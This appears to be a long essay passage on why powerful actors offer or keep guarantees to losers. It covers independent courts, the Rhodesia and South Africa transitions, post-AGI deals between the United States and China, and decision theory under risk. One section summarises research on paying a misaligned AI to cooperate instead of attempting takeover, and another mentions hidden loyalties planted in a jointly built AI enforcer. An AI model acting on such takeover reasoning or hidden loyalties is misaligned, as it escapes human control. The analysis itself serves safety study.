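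Tom Ginsburg used this reasoning to explain independent courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), a study of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. A party has little use for judges who can overrule the government until it thinks it may soon be in opposition and need somewhere to appeal. Political forces of similar strength drafted South Korea's 1987 constitution, none of them sure of winning the next election, and they created a powerful constitutional court. In Taiwan a single party dominated for decades, and the court became assertive only as that party's hold on power weakened.

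This explains why politicians create such courts, but not why the winners keep obeying them. Matthew Stephenson's "When the Devil Turns..." (2003) models obedience as a repeated bargain. Each party tolerates adverse rulings while in office because it wants its opponents to do the same later. The bargain lasts only if elections are competitive enough, the judges' rulings are moderate enough, and the parties are patient and risk-averse enough. A decisive strategic advantage removes one of these conditions, because a party that could win once and for all would have no reason to continue the bargain.

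Most research on the theory has asked whether political competition leads to independent courts. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, tested whether such courts protect leaders after they lose power. Using data on what happened to national leaders after they left office between 1960 and 2004, he found that those who had governed countries with independent courts were significantly more likely to escape punishment. This supports the theory but doesn't establish that the courts were responsible. Countries with independent judges also tend to be richer and to have a longer history of peaceful changes of government, and their leaders may have done less to deserve punishment.

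The theory may also hold outside democracies. *The "Case" for Independent Courts* (Davis 2024) argues that autocrats are more likely to tolerate or create independent courts when their risk of losing office is higher. *The Demand for Insurance* (Epperly and Zeng 2025) adds to the model how bad losing office would be, which corresponds to the protection, g, in the leader's calculation. But results from worldwide comparisons have depended heavily on whether researchers count states such as Russia and Kazakhstan as democracies.

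Competition can also have the opposite effect. Maria Popova compared disputes over the registration of parliamentary candidates in Russia and Ukraine in the early 2000s. Ukraine's elections were closer, and its courts were more likely to favour candidates allied with the government. An insecure ruler may want fair courts to protect him later, but may want compliant judges even more now. In 2011 a Ukrainian court jailed Yulia Tymoshenko, a former prime minister who had narrowly lost the 2010 presidential election to Viktor Yanukovych. Less than three years later Yanukovych fled the country, when he might have benefited from a court that his opponents trusted.

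### Rhodesia and South Africa

The white minorities that governed Rhodesia and South Africa both negotiated guarantees before they handed over power. South Africa's guarantees have lasted much better.

Rhodesia's whites made up about 5% of the population. In 1965 their government, under Ian Smith, declared independence from Britain rather than accept a path to majority rule. British Prime Minister Harold Wilson offered Smith terms aboard HMS Tiger in 1966 and again aboard HMS Fearless in 1968. Either offer would have let whites keep governing for years while African representation grew, but Smith's government refused both. In 1971 it accepted a third set of terms, but the deal lapsed after a British commission found that most Africans opposed it. In 1977 Smith turned down an Anglo-American plan.

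By then he was fighting a guerrilla war under international sanctions, and Portugal's withdrawal from Mozambique had opened a long border to his enemies. In 1978 he made a deal with moderate African leaders that reserved 28 of 100 parliamentary seats for whites, but the war continued. The Lancaster House agreement of December 1979 ended it. Whites received 20 of 100 seats, and for seven years parliament could abolish those seats only by a unanimous vote. For ten years, the new government could take land by force only in limited circumstances and with full compensation.

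Smith seems to have overestimated his own strength and refused insurance that would have required little of him. But it is less clear that the earlier offers would have protected his side, because the nationalists who later governed were not a party to the talks of 1966 and 1968 and could have revised those terms once in power. Refusing also kept Smith's government in power for another decade, which is what many of its supporters wanted.

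At first the winners were generous. Robert Mugabe, whose party won 57 seats in 1980, kept a white general in command of the armed forces for some months and made a white farmers' leader his minister of agriculture. But parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987, within months of becoming legally able to do so. The limits on taking land expired in 1990, and the government promptly widened its powers to take it. Mass seizures began only in 2000, after Mugabe had lost a referendum and faced a strong opposition for the first time. Zimbabwe's white farmers lost most of their roughly 4,500 commercial farms within a few years. In 2008 a regional tribunal ruled in favour of some of the farmers. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the region's governments then suspended the tribunal.

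South Africa's National Party, in power since 1948, negotiated while it still controlled the army. It wanted permanent power-sharing but got only a temporary arrangement. The interim constitution of 1993 entitled any party with 5% of the seats to a proportional share of cabinet posts for five years, and allowed any party with 20% to name a deputy president. The African National Congress (ANC) won the 1994 election with about 63% of the vote, and the last white president, F. W. de Klerk, became one of Nelson Mandela's two deputies.

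The elected parliament, where the ANC would have by far the most votes, was to write the final constitution. To make this acceptable, the parties had agreed on 34 principles beforehand, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that the text complied with them. In September 1996 the court sent the text back because parts of it did not comply. It approved a revised version in December.

| Protection | What became of it |
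|---|---|
| Zimbabwe: 20 reserved seats | Parliament abolished them in 1987 |
| Zimbabwe: limits on taking land | They expired in 1990, and mass seizures began in 2000 |
| South Africa: guaranteed cabinet posts | The National Party left the government in 1996, and the rule lapsed in 1999 |
| South Africa: property rights and an independent court | They survived, including an attempt to amend the property clause in 2021 |

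In both countries, the guarantees of a place in politics ended first. Reserved seats and cabinet posts protected a small group from the majority, so nobody else had a reason to defend them. The court and the bill of rights protect anyone who loses, and have helped opposition parties, the ANC's own factions and ordinary litigants. They may eventually help the ANC itself, which fell to 40% of the vote in 2024 and had to form a coalition.

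The two-thirds majority needed to amend South Africa's constitution has also helped, and it stopped a 2021 amendment that would have allowed the state to take land without compensation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the ANC had more than two thirds of the seats from 2004 to 2009 and left the property clause alone. It had good reason to, since white South Africans owned much of the country's capital and seizures would have frightened investors. Zimbabwe's government had a similar reason to leave white farmers alone, and largely did so for twenty years, until it feared losing office more than ruining the economy. South Africa's protection could weaken too, as a law signed in January 2025 allows the state to pay nothing for land in some circumstances.

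These two cases suggest that a guarantee lasts longer if the victor has its own uses for it and if the losers still have something the victor needs. Two cases can't establish a rule, though, and these countries differ in many other ways. A rival with a decisive strategic advantage might need nothing from the leader, and then neither condition would hold for long.

### Enforcing a deal between AI powers

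If a dominant victor would have no reason of its own to keep a bargain, the parties could try to create a reason while they are still roughly equal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay by Fin Moorhouse, considers how the United States and China might do this for an agreement to share future resources, made before either knows who would come out ahead. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a state that could win lasting dominance by cheating, so the essay explores stronger methods.

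The simplest arrangement is balanced growth, in which both sides grow in proportion, watch each other, and retaliate against small violations before they become large ones. This makes the settlement a series of repeated dealings, which can work if each side can observe the other's capabilities, both care enough about the future, and no single violation is decisive. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons are precedents, and the parties checked compliance with satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from attacking. The two AI powers could likewise each leave their own systems open to being disabled by the other.

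The weakness of this arrangement is that a state might be able to assemble the technology it needs to break away without being seen, as Forethought concedes. An algorithm is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A leader whose advantage is real would also give up more under this arrangement than under a bare promise, because it would have to remain vulnerable to a rival it could have disarmed.

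Staying vulnerable may still be worthwhile. Suppose it adds a 2% risk of losing nearly everything, which raises the premium in the worked example from 0.046 to about 0.126. If it also raises reliability from 0.1 to 0.8, the break-even doubt falls from 13% to 5%.

Staged renegotiation requires less trust. A first agreement might cover only the resources that will be usable within twenty years and commit both sides to negotiate again towards the end of that period. Neither side then has to make permanent concessions about a future it does not understand. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. After the thirty years, the members chose to ban mining instead of dividing the minerals.

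However, no country had come to dominate Antarctica in the meantime. If one side is much stronger when the talks reopen, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the weaker side will lose its protection just when it needs it. Both sides may also compete for a better bargaining position as the date approaches, which could make the first agreement break down before then. The guarantees in Zimbabwe had the same flaw. A safer design would fix each side's minimum share permanently and leave only the details open to renegotiation, though a strong party could exploit any discretion in those details.

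AI might also allow states to bind themselves. Under one proposal, a state would let an AI system control retaliation and carry out its threats even when doing so no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system applied this idea to nuclear war, and an AI version could respond to small violations in proportion. In another version, each side would install the terms of the deal in a system able to damage that side if it cheated, so the victor would keep its promise for fear of the damage.

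The other side can rely on such a device only if it knows that the device does what its owner claims. Inspectors would need to examine some of a state's most sensitive software and be sure that nobody could switch the device off or build a rival system elsewhere. Forethought notes that this brings back the problem of observation, now applied to the device itself. Even a working device can misfire and automatically punish a violation that never happened, and the state that installed it has deliberately made it hard to stop.

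The most ambitious proposal is for the parties to build an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the terms and strong enough to deter either party. States have never created such a force, because whoever captured it would rule everyone else. Forethought suggests that AI could reduce this danger, since the two sides would design the controlling systems together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check. The two sides could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency, so that each would find it harder to manage alone. Goldstein and Salib, whom the essay cites, propose that the powers develop frontier AI jointly.

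An AI enforcer built jointly by both sides could hold them to the bargain in principle, but this would be difficult in practice. If one side understood the technology better, it might plant a hidden loyalty that the other could not detect. If the enforcer accidentally followed the wrong goals, both sides would have given a decisive advantage to a machine. They would also need to build it before either pulled ahead, and keep giving it enough resources to stay stronger than both. A leading side already convinced of its superiority would be reluctant to do this.

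Forethought is fairly unsure whether a deal on this scale could be enforced, but is more hopeful than not. It expects the methods to work best in combination, but adds that the most promising ones may seem too strange or untested to the officials who would have to adopt them. Combining methods would help if their failures were independent. If three methods each had a 40% chance of holding, and any one was enough, the bargain would then survive 78% of the time. But a single secret breakthrough could defeat all three at once, and the more likely that is, the closer the bargain's chance of survival comes to 40%.

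## How attitudes to risk change the answer

The break-even doubt of 1.5% in the worked example depends on logarithmic utility. A leader that values resources in another way can face the same odds and the same terms and reach the opposite decision. In that example there are 10,000 units in total, a leader that excludes others and loses keeps 1, and a settlement gives the weaker side a tenth. If the others are certain to keep the bargain, the thresholds are:

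| Utility of x units | Premium (c) | Protection (g) | Break-even doubt (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x/1,000), which levels off near 1 | 0.00008 | 0.63 | 0.01% |
| Base-10 logarithm of x | 0.046 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Square root of x | 5.1 | 30.6 | 14% |
| x (linear values) | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| x squared | 19 million | 1 million | 95% |

In every row, the leader gives up 1,000 units if it is strong and gains 999 if it is weak. These amounts are almost equal, so in this example the premium and the protection differ in value only because of how the leader values resources. A thousand units matter much more to someone who has 1 than to someone who already has 9,000. The first three rows describe risk-averse leaders, who prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

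A leader with linear values should include others on these terms only if it thinks its chance of being weak is at least about 50%. Hatred of the rival doesn't change this threshold, because if the leader counts every unit the rival holds as a unit lost, the premium and the protection both double.

Such a leader does have a reason to include others if excluding them would lead to a destructive war. Suppose a war would destroy 5% of the total, whoever won, and a settlement would prevent it. A strong leader would get 9,500 units by fighting and 9,000 by settling. The premium falls from 1,000 to 500 and the threshold from 50% to 33%. If the war would destroy 9%, the threshold falls to about 9%. At 10%, the war would destroy as much as the leader gives away by settling, so the leader should settle even if it is almost certain of winning. If the leader's values are linear, only the expected damage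 matters, so an even chance of a war that would destroy 18% has the same effect as a certain war that would destroy 9%. But a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to win without a fight and so avoid this damage.

### An early deal between two great powers

Fin Moorhouse's essay for Forethought uses logarithmic utility to model a bargain between the United States and China. Each starts with control of 10 units. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both know this and agree on the odds.

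If the United States has a probability p of winning, its expected utility without a deal is 4p and China's is 4(1 − p). The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an actor values as much as the gamble. Here it is 10^(4p) units for the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China. At even odds, both are 100 units, although each side would win about 5,000 on average. Together they need 200 of the 10,000 units to be as well off as without a deal. They can divide the surplus of 9,800 units, or 98% of the total, however they like.

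The surplus shrinks as one side becomes the favourite. The last column repeats the calculation with square-root utility.

| Chance that the favourite wins | Surplus, logarithmic utility | Surplus, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% | 17.6% |
| 95% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| 99% | 8.8% | 1.9% |

On the logarithmic scale, a favourite with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of the total, while its rival would accept as little as about 0.01%. A deal is still possible, but the favourite would get nearly everything. The favourite would accept an even split only if its chance were below about 92.5%, because above that its gamble is worth more than 5,000 units, half the total. With linear values there is no surplus at any odds, because each side wants at least its average winnings, and those add up to the whole.

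Moorhouse also shows that the expected surplus shrinks as the two sides wait. If both reason well from shared evidence, they cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because they would already have adjusted their estimate for any shift they expected. The odds may still move either way, and the surplus falls more when they move towards certainty than it rises when they move the same amount away from it.

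Suppose the United States has an 80% chance today, and next year's news is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 70%. Today's surplus is 8,409 units. Next year's will be either 6,016 or 9,353, an average of 7,685, so waiting loses 724 units on average.

The favourite may still want to wait. If the two sides always divided the surplus evenly, the United States would get 5,789 units today. By waiting, it would get either 6,989 or 5,308, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. China would get 4,211 today, but waiting is worth only 3,759 to it. China should therefore improve its offer. If it gives the United States 6,150 units now and keeps 3,850, both sides do better than by waiting.

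This argument assumes that both sides learn the same things. A leader that expects good news from a secret project, or thinks its rival is misreading the evidence, may believe the odds will shift in its favor. It would then hold out for better terms than its rival sees reason to offer.

### When both sides expect to win

Overconfident rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to more than 100%. In Moorhouse's model, each side would then demand the certainty equivalent of its own estimate. If both put their chance of winning at about 92.5%, each demands 5,000 units, and the two demands add up to exactly the whole. If both estimates are higher, no fixed division satisfies both sides. Yet the true odds might be even, and the two sides would then be giving up a surplus of 98%.

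One side can be more confident if the other is less so. A side that is 99% sure of winning demands 9,120 units, but a deal is still possible if the other puts its own chance below about 74%. With square-root utility, two equally confident sides can reach a deal only if each puts its chance of winning at no more than about 70%. With linear utility, that limit is 50%, so any overconfidence rules out a deal unless the two sides also want to avoid the damage of a war.

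Two governments could easily both be above 92.5%. The officials in Friedman's survey were badly overconfident, and each government would hardly be impartial in judging its own strength.

The two sides can have more of this overconfidence and still agree if the terms depend on who turns out to be stronger. If both are 95% sure of winning, each demands at least 6,310 units of a fixed division, so they cannot agree on one. But a 5% doubt is still enough for both to sign the settlement in the worked example. The drawback is that the loser has to collect its tenth from a rival that has just become dominant, whereas under a fixed division each side can hold its share from the start.

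### Objections to early deals

Moorhouse worries most that people would make enormously important decisions before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests limiting the fraction of future resources that anyone can commit early, perhaps to 10%, and letting a court or a trusted AI system cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. The limit would still allow a settlement like the one in the worked example. The power to cancel is more dangerous, because a victor would have a strong incentive to claim that the bargain had been a mistake.

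Commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary that Moorhouse posted on EA Forum under the name finm, OscarD objected that two powers sharing the future might go on to fight, threaten each other and waste resources by competing for them in space. OscarD preferred a joint superintelligence in which each side had some influence. Each side presumably believes that its own moral outlook is correct, and so should expect fair moral reflection to confirm it. This confidence makes a deal easier because each side thinks it is getting more than the other realises, whereas confidence about winning a contest makes a deal harder because it raises what each side demands.

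Will Aldred added that a united front would help if humans ever met an alien civilisation. Michael Dickens replied that if the two powers were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely. This objection applies to the model, which assumes that somebody always ends up with 10,000 units. If both sides might lose everything to a system that neither controls, racing is worth less than the model implies, and so is any deal that lets the race continue.

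Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that the deals in the essay did more than "scrape the surface" of what was possible. He suggested that the parties might agree only on general principles and trust wiser future actors to interpret them fairly. This is risky for a leader that wants insurance, because the rival that won could be the one interpreting the principles.

A reader of another copy of the summary, on LessWrong, proposed that some agents could insure one another after the event. The winners would compensate the losers, either under an earlier general agreement or because they reasoned that agents like themselves would do the same in their place. The reader conceded that some agents might not be capable of this by the first crucial moment. If rivals were capable of it, a settlement would be largely unnecessary, as it would be if the victors were merciful. A comment on Forethought's newsletter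 was more pessimistic, pointing out that powerful parties have often broken deals once they could.

### Rules that ignore the odds

A leader that distrusts every estimate of its own doubt may want a rule that does not require one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. (The others are infinite or unbounded value and goods that nobody can compare.) Several alternative rules give different answers in the worked example, again assuming that the others are certain to keep the bargain:

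| Rule | Logarithmic utility | Linear values |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Include if doubt is above 1.5% | Include if doubt is above 50% |
| Risk-weighted utility, with squared probabilities | Include if doubt is above 0.75% | Include if doubt is above 29% |
| Maximin | Always include | Always include |
| Minimax regret | Always include | Never include |

A leader that follows maximin chooses the option whose worst result is best. Exclusion could leave it with 1 unit, while a reliable settlement would leave it with at least 1,000, so it includes others even if the chance that it is weak is one in a million. For a leader with logarithmic utility and a 0.1% chance of being weak, exclusion is as good as getting 9,908 units for certain and inclusion is as good as getting 8,980, so following maximin would lose it the equivalent of about 930 units.

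A maximin leader would not stop at guaranteeing the weaker side a tenth of the total. Guaranteeing half would raise the worst result to 5,000 units, so the leader would choose equal shares however strong it was. John Rawls argued in 1971 that people would use maximin to choose social arrangements from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy. John Harsanyi had shown in 1955 that people who maximised expected utility behind such a veil would choose the arrangement with the greatest weighted sum of individual utilities. Forethought's essay compares early deals to choices behind a partial veil, and assumes that the parties would behave roughly as Harsanyi supposed. A confident leader has little doubt about which position it will occupy, so Harsanyi's approach requires far smaller concessions from it than Rawls's does.

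A maximin leader also has no reason to prefer inclusion if the rivals might break their promise, because the worst result is then 1 unit under either option. If the settlement also gave the rivals a way to make defeat slightly worse, the leader would have to exclude them.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an option delivers and the best that was available in the same circumstances. On the logarithmic scale, excluding others carries a regret of 3 if the leader is weak, while including them carries a regret of only 0.046 if the leader is strong, so the leader includes them. With linear values, the regret is 999 for excluding and 1,000 for including. Because the second is larger by one unit, the leader excludes others.

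Minimax regret ignores both how likely the leader is to be weak and how reliable the rivals are. If the rivals break their word, the leader ends up with 1 unit whichever option it chose, so it has no regret. On the logarithmic scale, a leader following this rule would therefore give up a tenth of everything for a promise that victors kept one time in a million.

People who are averse to ambiguity prefer known odds to unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. One way to model this attitude is to judge each option by the least favourable probability that seems credible. A leader who can say only that its doubt lies between 0.1% and 10% would then use 10%. At that level, exclusion has an expected utility of 3.60 and a reliable settlement has 3.86, so the leader includes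 others.

But the leader knows no more about its rivals' honesty than about their strength. If their reliability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the leader has to treat their promise as worthless. The settlement is then worth only 3.56, so the leader excludes its rivals. Inclusion is better only if the lowest reliability the leader finds credible is above 14%.

The philosopher Lara Buchak takes probabilities into account but allows people to be more cautious than expected utility theory permits. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on the blog M-Phi, begins by rewriting expected utility as the worst result plus a series of improvements, each multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. In the worked example, exclusion is worth 0 + (1 − q) × 4, and a reliable settlement is worth 3 + (1 − q) × 0.954.

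In Buchak's theory, a cautious person can give improvements over the worst outcome less weight than their probabilities, for instance by squaring the probabilities. For a leader with a doubt of 1%, the improvements then count at 98% instead of 99%. Exclusion is worth 3.920 and inclusion 3.935, so this leader includes others, although the usual calculation favours exclusion here. Squaring roughly halves the break-even doubt on the logarithmic scale. For linear values, it lowers the break-even doubt from 50% to 29%, so a leader can have reason to insure itself even if each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last.

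*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the theory to represent maximin and its optimistic opposite, maximax, under which a leader looks only at the best result and always excludes others. Some philosophers argue that the new theory is unnecessary because expected utility can accommodate all the same preferences. They might, for example, count the recklessness of having gambled a nation's future as part of the outcome. A leader that accepted this would still want more insurance, but because recklessness would make the outcome itself worse.

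### Leaders who fear decline

These rules are advice about how to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* reviews evidence that people often do not choose as expected utility theory requires. Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is among the most popular accounts of how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain. They also tend to play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses.

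The reference point can reverse a leader's decision. Suppose pleasure grows with the square root of a gain and pain with the square root of a loss. A leader that starts from nothing counts every result as a gain, and its break-even doubt is the usual 14%. A leader that already regards all 10,000 units as its own counts anything less as a loss. If it is strong, giving away a tenth causes 31.6 units of pain, while if it is weak, the settlement reduces the pain of defeat only from 100 to 94.9, so its break-even doubt is 86%.

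A leader that regards 1,000 units as its own can more easily see the value of insurance, because the settlement guarantees it exactly that amount. If losses hurt it twice as much as equal gains please it, its break-even doubt is about 8%.

There is a lot of evidence that people seek risk when they face losses. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies, research on managers and professional investors, and a study of 109,658 Chinese subjects. It also cites an experiment by Grimm and colleagues in which people preferred to share risks when they stood to gain and to gamble when they stood to lose. None of these people were deciding the future of a state, and a government has more time and more advisers than a subject in an experiment. But its officials may also seek risk when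 they face losses, and they may all share the same reference point.

Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is often used to illustrate prospect theory. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they preferred the gamble to withdrawing from China. However, even a risk-averse government could have attacked if it expected to grow weaker every month, because of Fearon's commitment problem. The case is therefore weak evidence for prospect theory.

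If the theory does apply to leaders, it makes inclusive settlements harder to reach. A leader whose advantage in AI is shrinking has good reason to want a settlement, but it may still regard the whole future as its own and see any settlement as a loss. It may accept the same terms more readily early on, before it gets used to the idea of winning everything.

Prospect theory also holds that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which favours insurance. By the average estimate that Lauzier and colleagues quote, people treat a 99% chance of a gain as if it were about 95%. A leader with logarithmic utility and 1% doubt would then act as though the doubt were about 5%, and would include others in the settlement. This could compensate for some overconfidence, but not in a leader that refuses to admit even 1% doubt.

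### Actors who would rather gamble

Some actors seek risk even when they stand to gain. Lauzier and colleagues show that if several risk-seeking parties hold equal shares of a fixed total, each would prefer a fair lottery in which the winner takes everything. With two parties and utility equal to the square of resources, a guaranteed 5,000 units gives a utility of 25 million, while an even chance of 10,000 gives an expected utility of 50 million. Neither party would gain by replacing the lottery with a guaranteed equal split.

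They also prove that every efficient division among risk-seeking parties is a winner-takes-all lottery. A division is efficient if no party can be made better off without making another worse off. In a mixed population, the risk-seekers gamble among themselves, while the risk-averse share, so they gain and lose together. A lottery is much less destructive than a war, so two risk-seeking powers should both prefer tossing a coin to fighting over the same prize. But the loser of the toss would have nothing left to protect and every reason to fight anyway.

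A more realistic model in the same paper describes people whose utility eventually levels off but who give small chances too much weight. With the average estimate of that weighting, groups of about eight or more similar parties prefer a winner-takes-all gamble when the total is small, but do better by sharing when it is large enough. The long-term future is presumably as large as any total could be, which is encouraging for inclusion. But the result depends on utility levelling off enough, as logarithmic utility does and linear utility does not, and it does not directly cover a contest between two powers.

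Actors with linear values are indifferent between a gamble and getting its average outcome for certain, and they are hard to satisfy with a small share. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers whether people could offer a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, enough to make it cooperate instead of trying to take over. If the AI has linear values and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Besides leaving people with less than half, such a large share might soon enable the AI to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe the offer.

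A risk-averse AI needs to be offered far less. Suppose its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, so that its utility levels off very quickly as its wealth grows. Suppose also that rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, and that the AI thinks people are 51% likely to pay what they promise. An offer of about $394 is then enough. If the AI's aversion to risk is 10,000 times weaker, people need to offer about $3.94 million, which is still trivial compared with the universe. Forethought therefore recommends that companies try to train their AIs to be risk-averse about resources.

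No payment is large enough to buy the cooperation of an AI that thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. Once the AI's utility has levelled off, a larger offer adds almost nothing, so the AI compares the two probabilities. For the same reason, a stranger who offered the whole universe with 50% credibility could not outbid an employer who offered $394 with 51% credibility. A leader whose rivals have similar preferences should put its effort into making a modest promise believable.

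In the worked example, the leader's choice is easier than the AI's. The AI has to give up its chance of victory to receive its payment, but a leader that includes others keeps nine tenths of the total if it is in fact strong. The leader can therefore have good reason to settle even if it trusts its own strength much more than its rivals' promises.

A leader with linear values can also profit from a rival's aversion to risk. In Moorhouse's model at even odds, the leader would demand slightly more than 5,000 units to settle, while a rival with logarithmic utility would demand only 100. If the leader took 8,000 and left the rival 2,000, both would be better off than if they competed. The leader would be selling the rival insurance, and would do so even though it is not averse to risk itself.

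Moorhouse gives a similar example in which the size of the economy is uncertain. Two parties each expect either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. One has logarithmic utility and values this gamble as much as a certain 31.6 units. It agrees to give the other party 30 units if the economy is large and receive 8 if it is small, which makes its gamble worth a certain 35.5 units. The other party has linear values, and its average rises from 55 to 66 units. Two parties with linear values would gain nothing from this trade, just as two powers with linear values would gain nothing from dividing the future early unless doing so also avoided a war.

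### Whose attitude counts

The people of a country may value resources differently from their government. If a fixed number of citizens share the country's resources equally and each has logarithmic utility, their break-even doubt is still 1.5%, because dividing the resources by the population lowers each citizen's utility by the same amount in every outcome and leaves the differences between outcomes unchanged. But victory might instead allow the country to support many more people at the same standard of living. If those future people count as much as present ones, value grows in proportion to resources and the break-even doubt is 50%. A government that claims to act for future generations could therefore justify a gamble that its living citizens would reject.

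A ruler's personal interests can make insurance more or less appealing. One person can enjoy only so much wealth, so a ruler should barely notice losing a tenth of the world's resources, and defeat may mean prison or death. Both are reasons to want insurance. But a settlement may protect the country and still do little for the ruler who signs it.

Suppose a ruler cares only about avoiding overthrow and punishment. If the country is strong, concessions raise the chance of an overthrow at home by 2 percentage points. If it is weak, the settlement raises the ruler's chance of a safe retirement from 10% to 30%. The premium is then 0.02 and the protection 0.2, so the ruler's break-even doubt is 9%. At any doubt between 1.5% and 9%, the ruler would exclude rivals whom the citizens had good reason to include. If the settlement did nothing for the ruler personally, the ruler would not include them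 at any level of doubt.

A ruler who is about to lose office anyway has even less to lose, and may choose a risky war because only victory could save them. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Forethought suggests that risk aversion is probably a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. People who rise to the top of a state or a company may be less risk-averse than most, since cautious people are less likely to take the risks needed to get there.

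Citizens have the strongest claim to decide how much risk to run, because they would bear most of the loss. They can also change what a ruler stands to lose. Forethought notes that most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, and that their employers design salaries and bonuses to make them take risks closer to those the fund wants. A country that wanted a more cautious ruler could do the opposite, for example by guaranteeing the ruler's safety and pension in a negotiated settlement.

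Companies can have the same conflict in reverse. An investor with equal stakes in two rival AI companies will own the same share of the winner whichever company wins, and so needs no insurance unless the contest itself destroys value. A founder whose whole fortune is in one of the companies would gain much more from a promise that the loser will keep a tenth.

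## How much to concede and to whom

The tenth of all resources in the worked example is an arbitrary figure, and a leader could guarantee the weaker side more or less than that. With logarithmic utility, the best amount is easy to find. Let t be the fraction that goes to whichever side turns out weaker. The leader keeps 1 − t if it is strong, and gets t if it is weak and the others keep the bargain. Up to a common factor, a small increase in t costs the leader (1 − q) / (1 − t) and gains it q × r / t. These are equal when

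t = q × r / (1 − q + q × r)

If the others are certain to keep the bargain, the best share t equals the leader's doubt q, so a leader with a doubt of 5% should guarantee the weaker side 5%. If the others would keep it only half the time, the best share falls to about 2.6%.

Most of the benefit comes from the first small guarantee. At a doubt of 5% and perfect reliability, exclusion has an expected utility of 3.800. Guaranteeing the weaker side 1% raises this to 3.896, guaranteeing 5% raises it to 3.914, and guaranteeing 10% brings it back down slightly to 3.907. A leader that balks at giving away a tenth can therefore get more than four fifths of the available benefit for a hundredth. Victors may also be more willing to honour a promise of 1% than one of 10%. (A leader with linear values has no use for partial cover. If its doubt is below 50%, the first unit it gives away is as bad a bargain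 as the last.)

These figures hold only if the rival agrees. A rival that could win much more by fighting will not settle for 1% just because that suits the leader.

### An offer to a rival of unknown strength

Suppose a leader and a rival have 1 unit to divide. The leader can offer the rival a fixed share, and the rival either accepts it or fights. The rival knows what share it could expect from conflict, but the leader knows only that this share lies between a and b, with every value equally likely. Conflict reduces the leader's payoff by k and the rival's by m. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff.

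A rival that expects a share s from conflict, minus losses of m, accepts any offer x that is at least s − m. The chance of acceptance is therefore (x + m − a) / (b − a).

Now let the leader raise its offer by a tiny amount, e. It pays e more to every rival that would have accepted anyway. It also wins over the rivals that were only just strong enough to refuse, and the chance of facing one of these is e / (b − a). Such a rival expects x + m from fighting, which would leave the leader with 1 − x − m − k, whereas a settlement leaves it with 1 − x. Each one it wins over therefore saves it k + m. Raising the offer is worthwhile as long as k + m is greater than x + m − a, so the leader should stop at

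x = a + k

The rival accepts that offer with probability (k + m) / (b − a). If k + m is at least b − a, the leader needs to offer only b − m, which even the strongest possible rival would accept.

For illustration, let the rival's expected share lie between 0.05 and 0.45:

| Cost of conflict to each side | Best offer | Chance of acceptance | Leader's average with this offer | Leader's average if it offers nothing |
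|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.713 | 0.700 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.700 | 0.672 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 75% | 0.713 | 0.663 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.750 | 0.672 |

The leader does better in the last row than in the first because there is no conflict in the last row, although conflict there would be four times as costly. In the first row, the best offer is barely better than making no offer. A leader that expects a quick and easy victory will usually think it is in the first row.

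Powell calls this problem the risk-return trade-off. A larger offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for whoever makes it, and the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser's chapter on coercive diplomacy, describes the same tension from the stronger side, which wants the largest possible concessions without having to fight a war.

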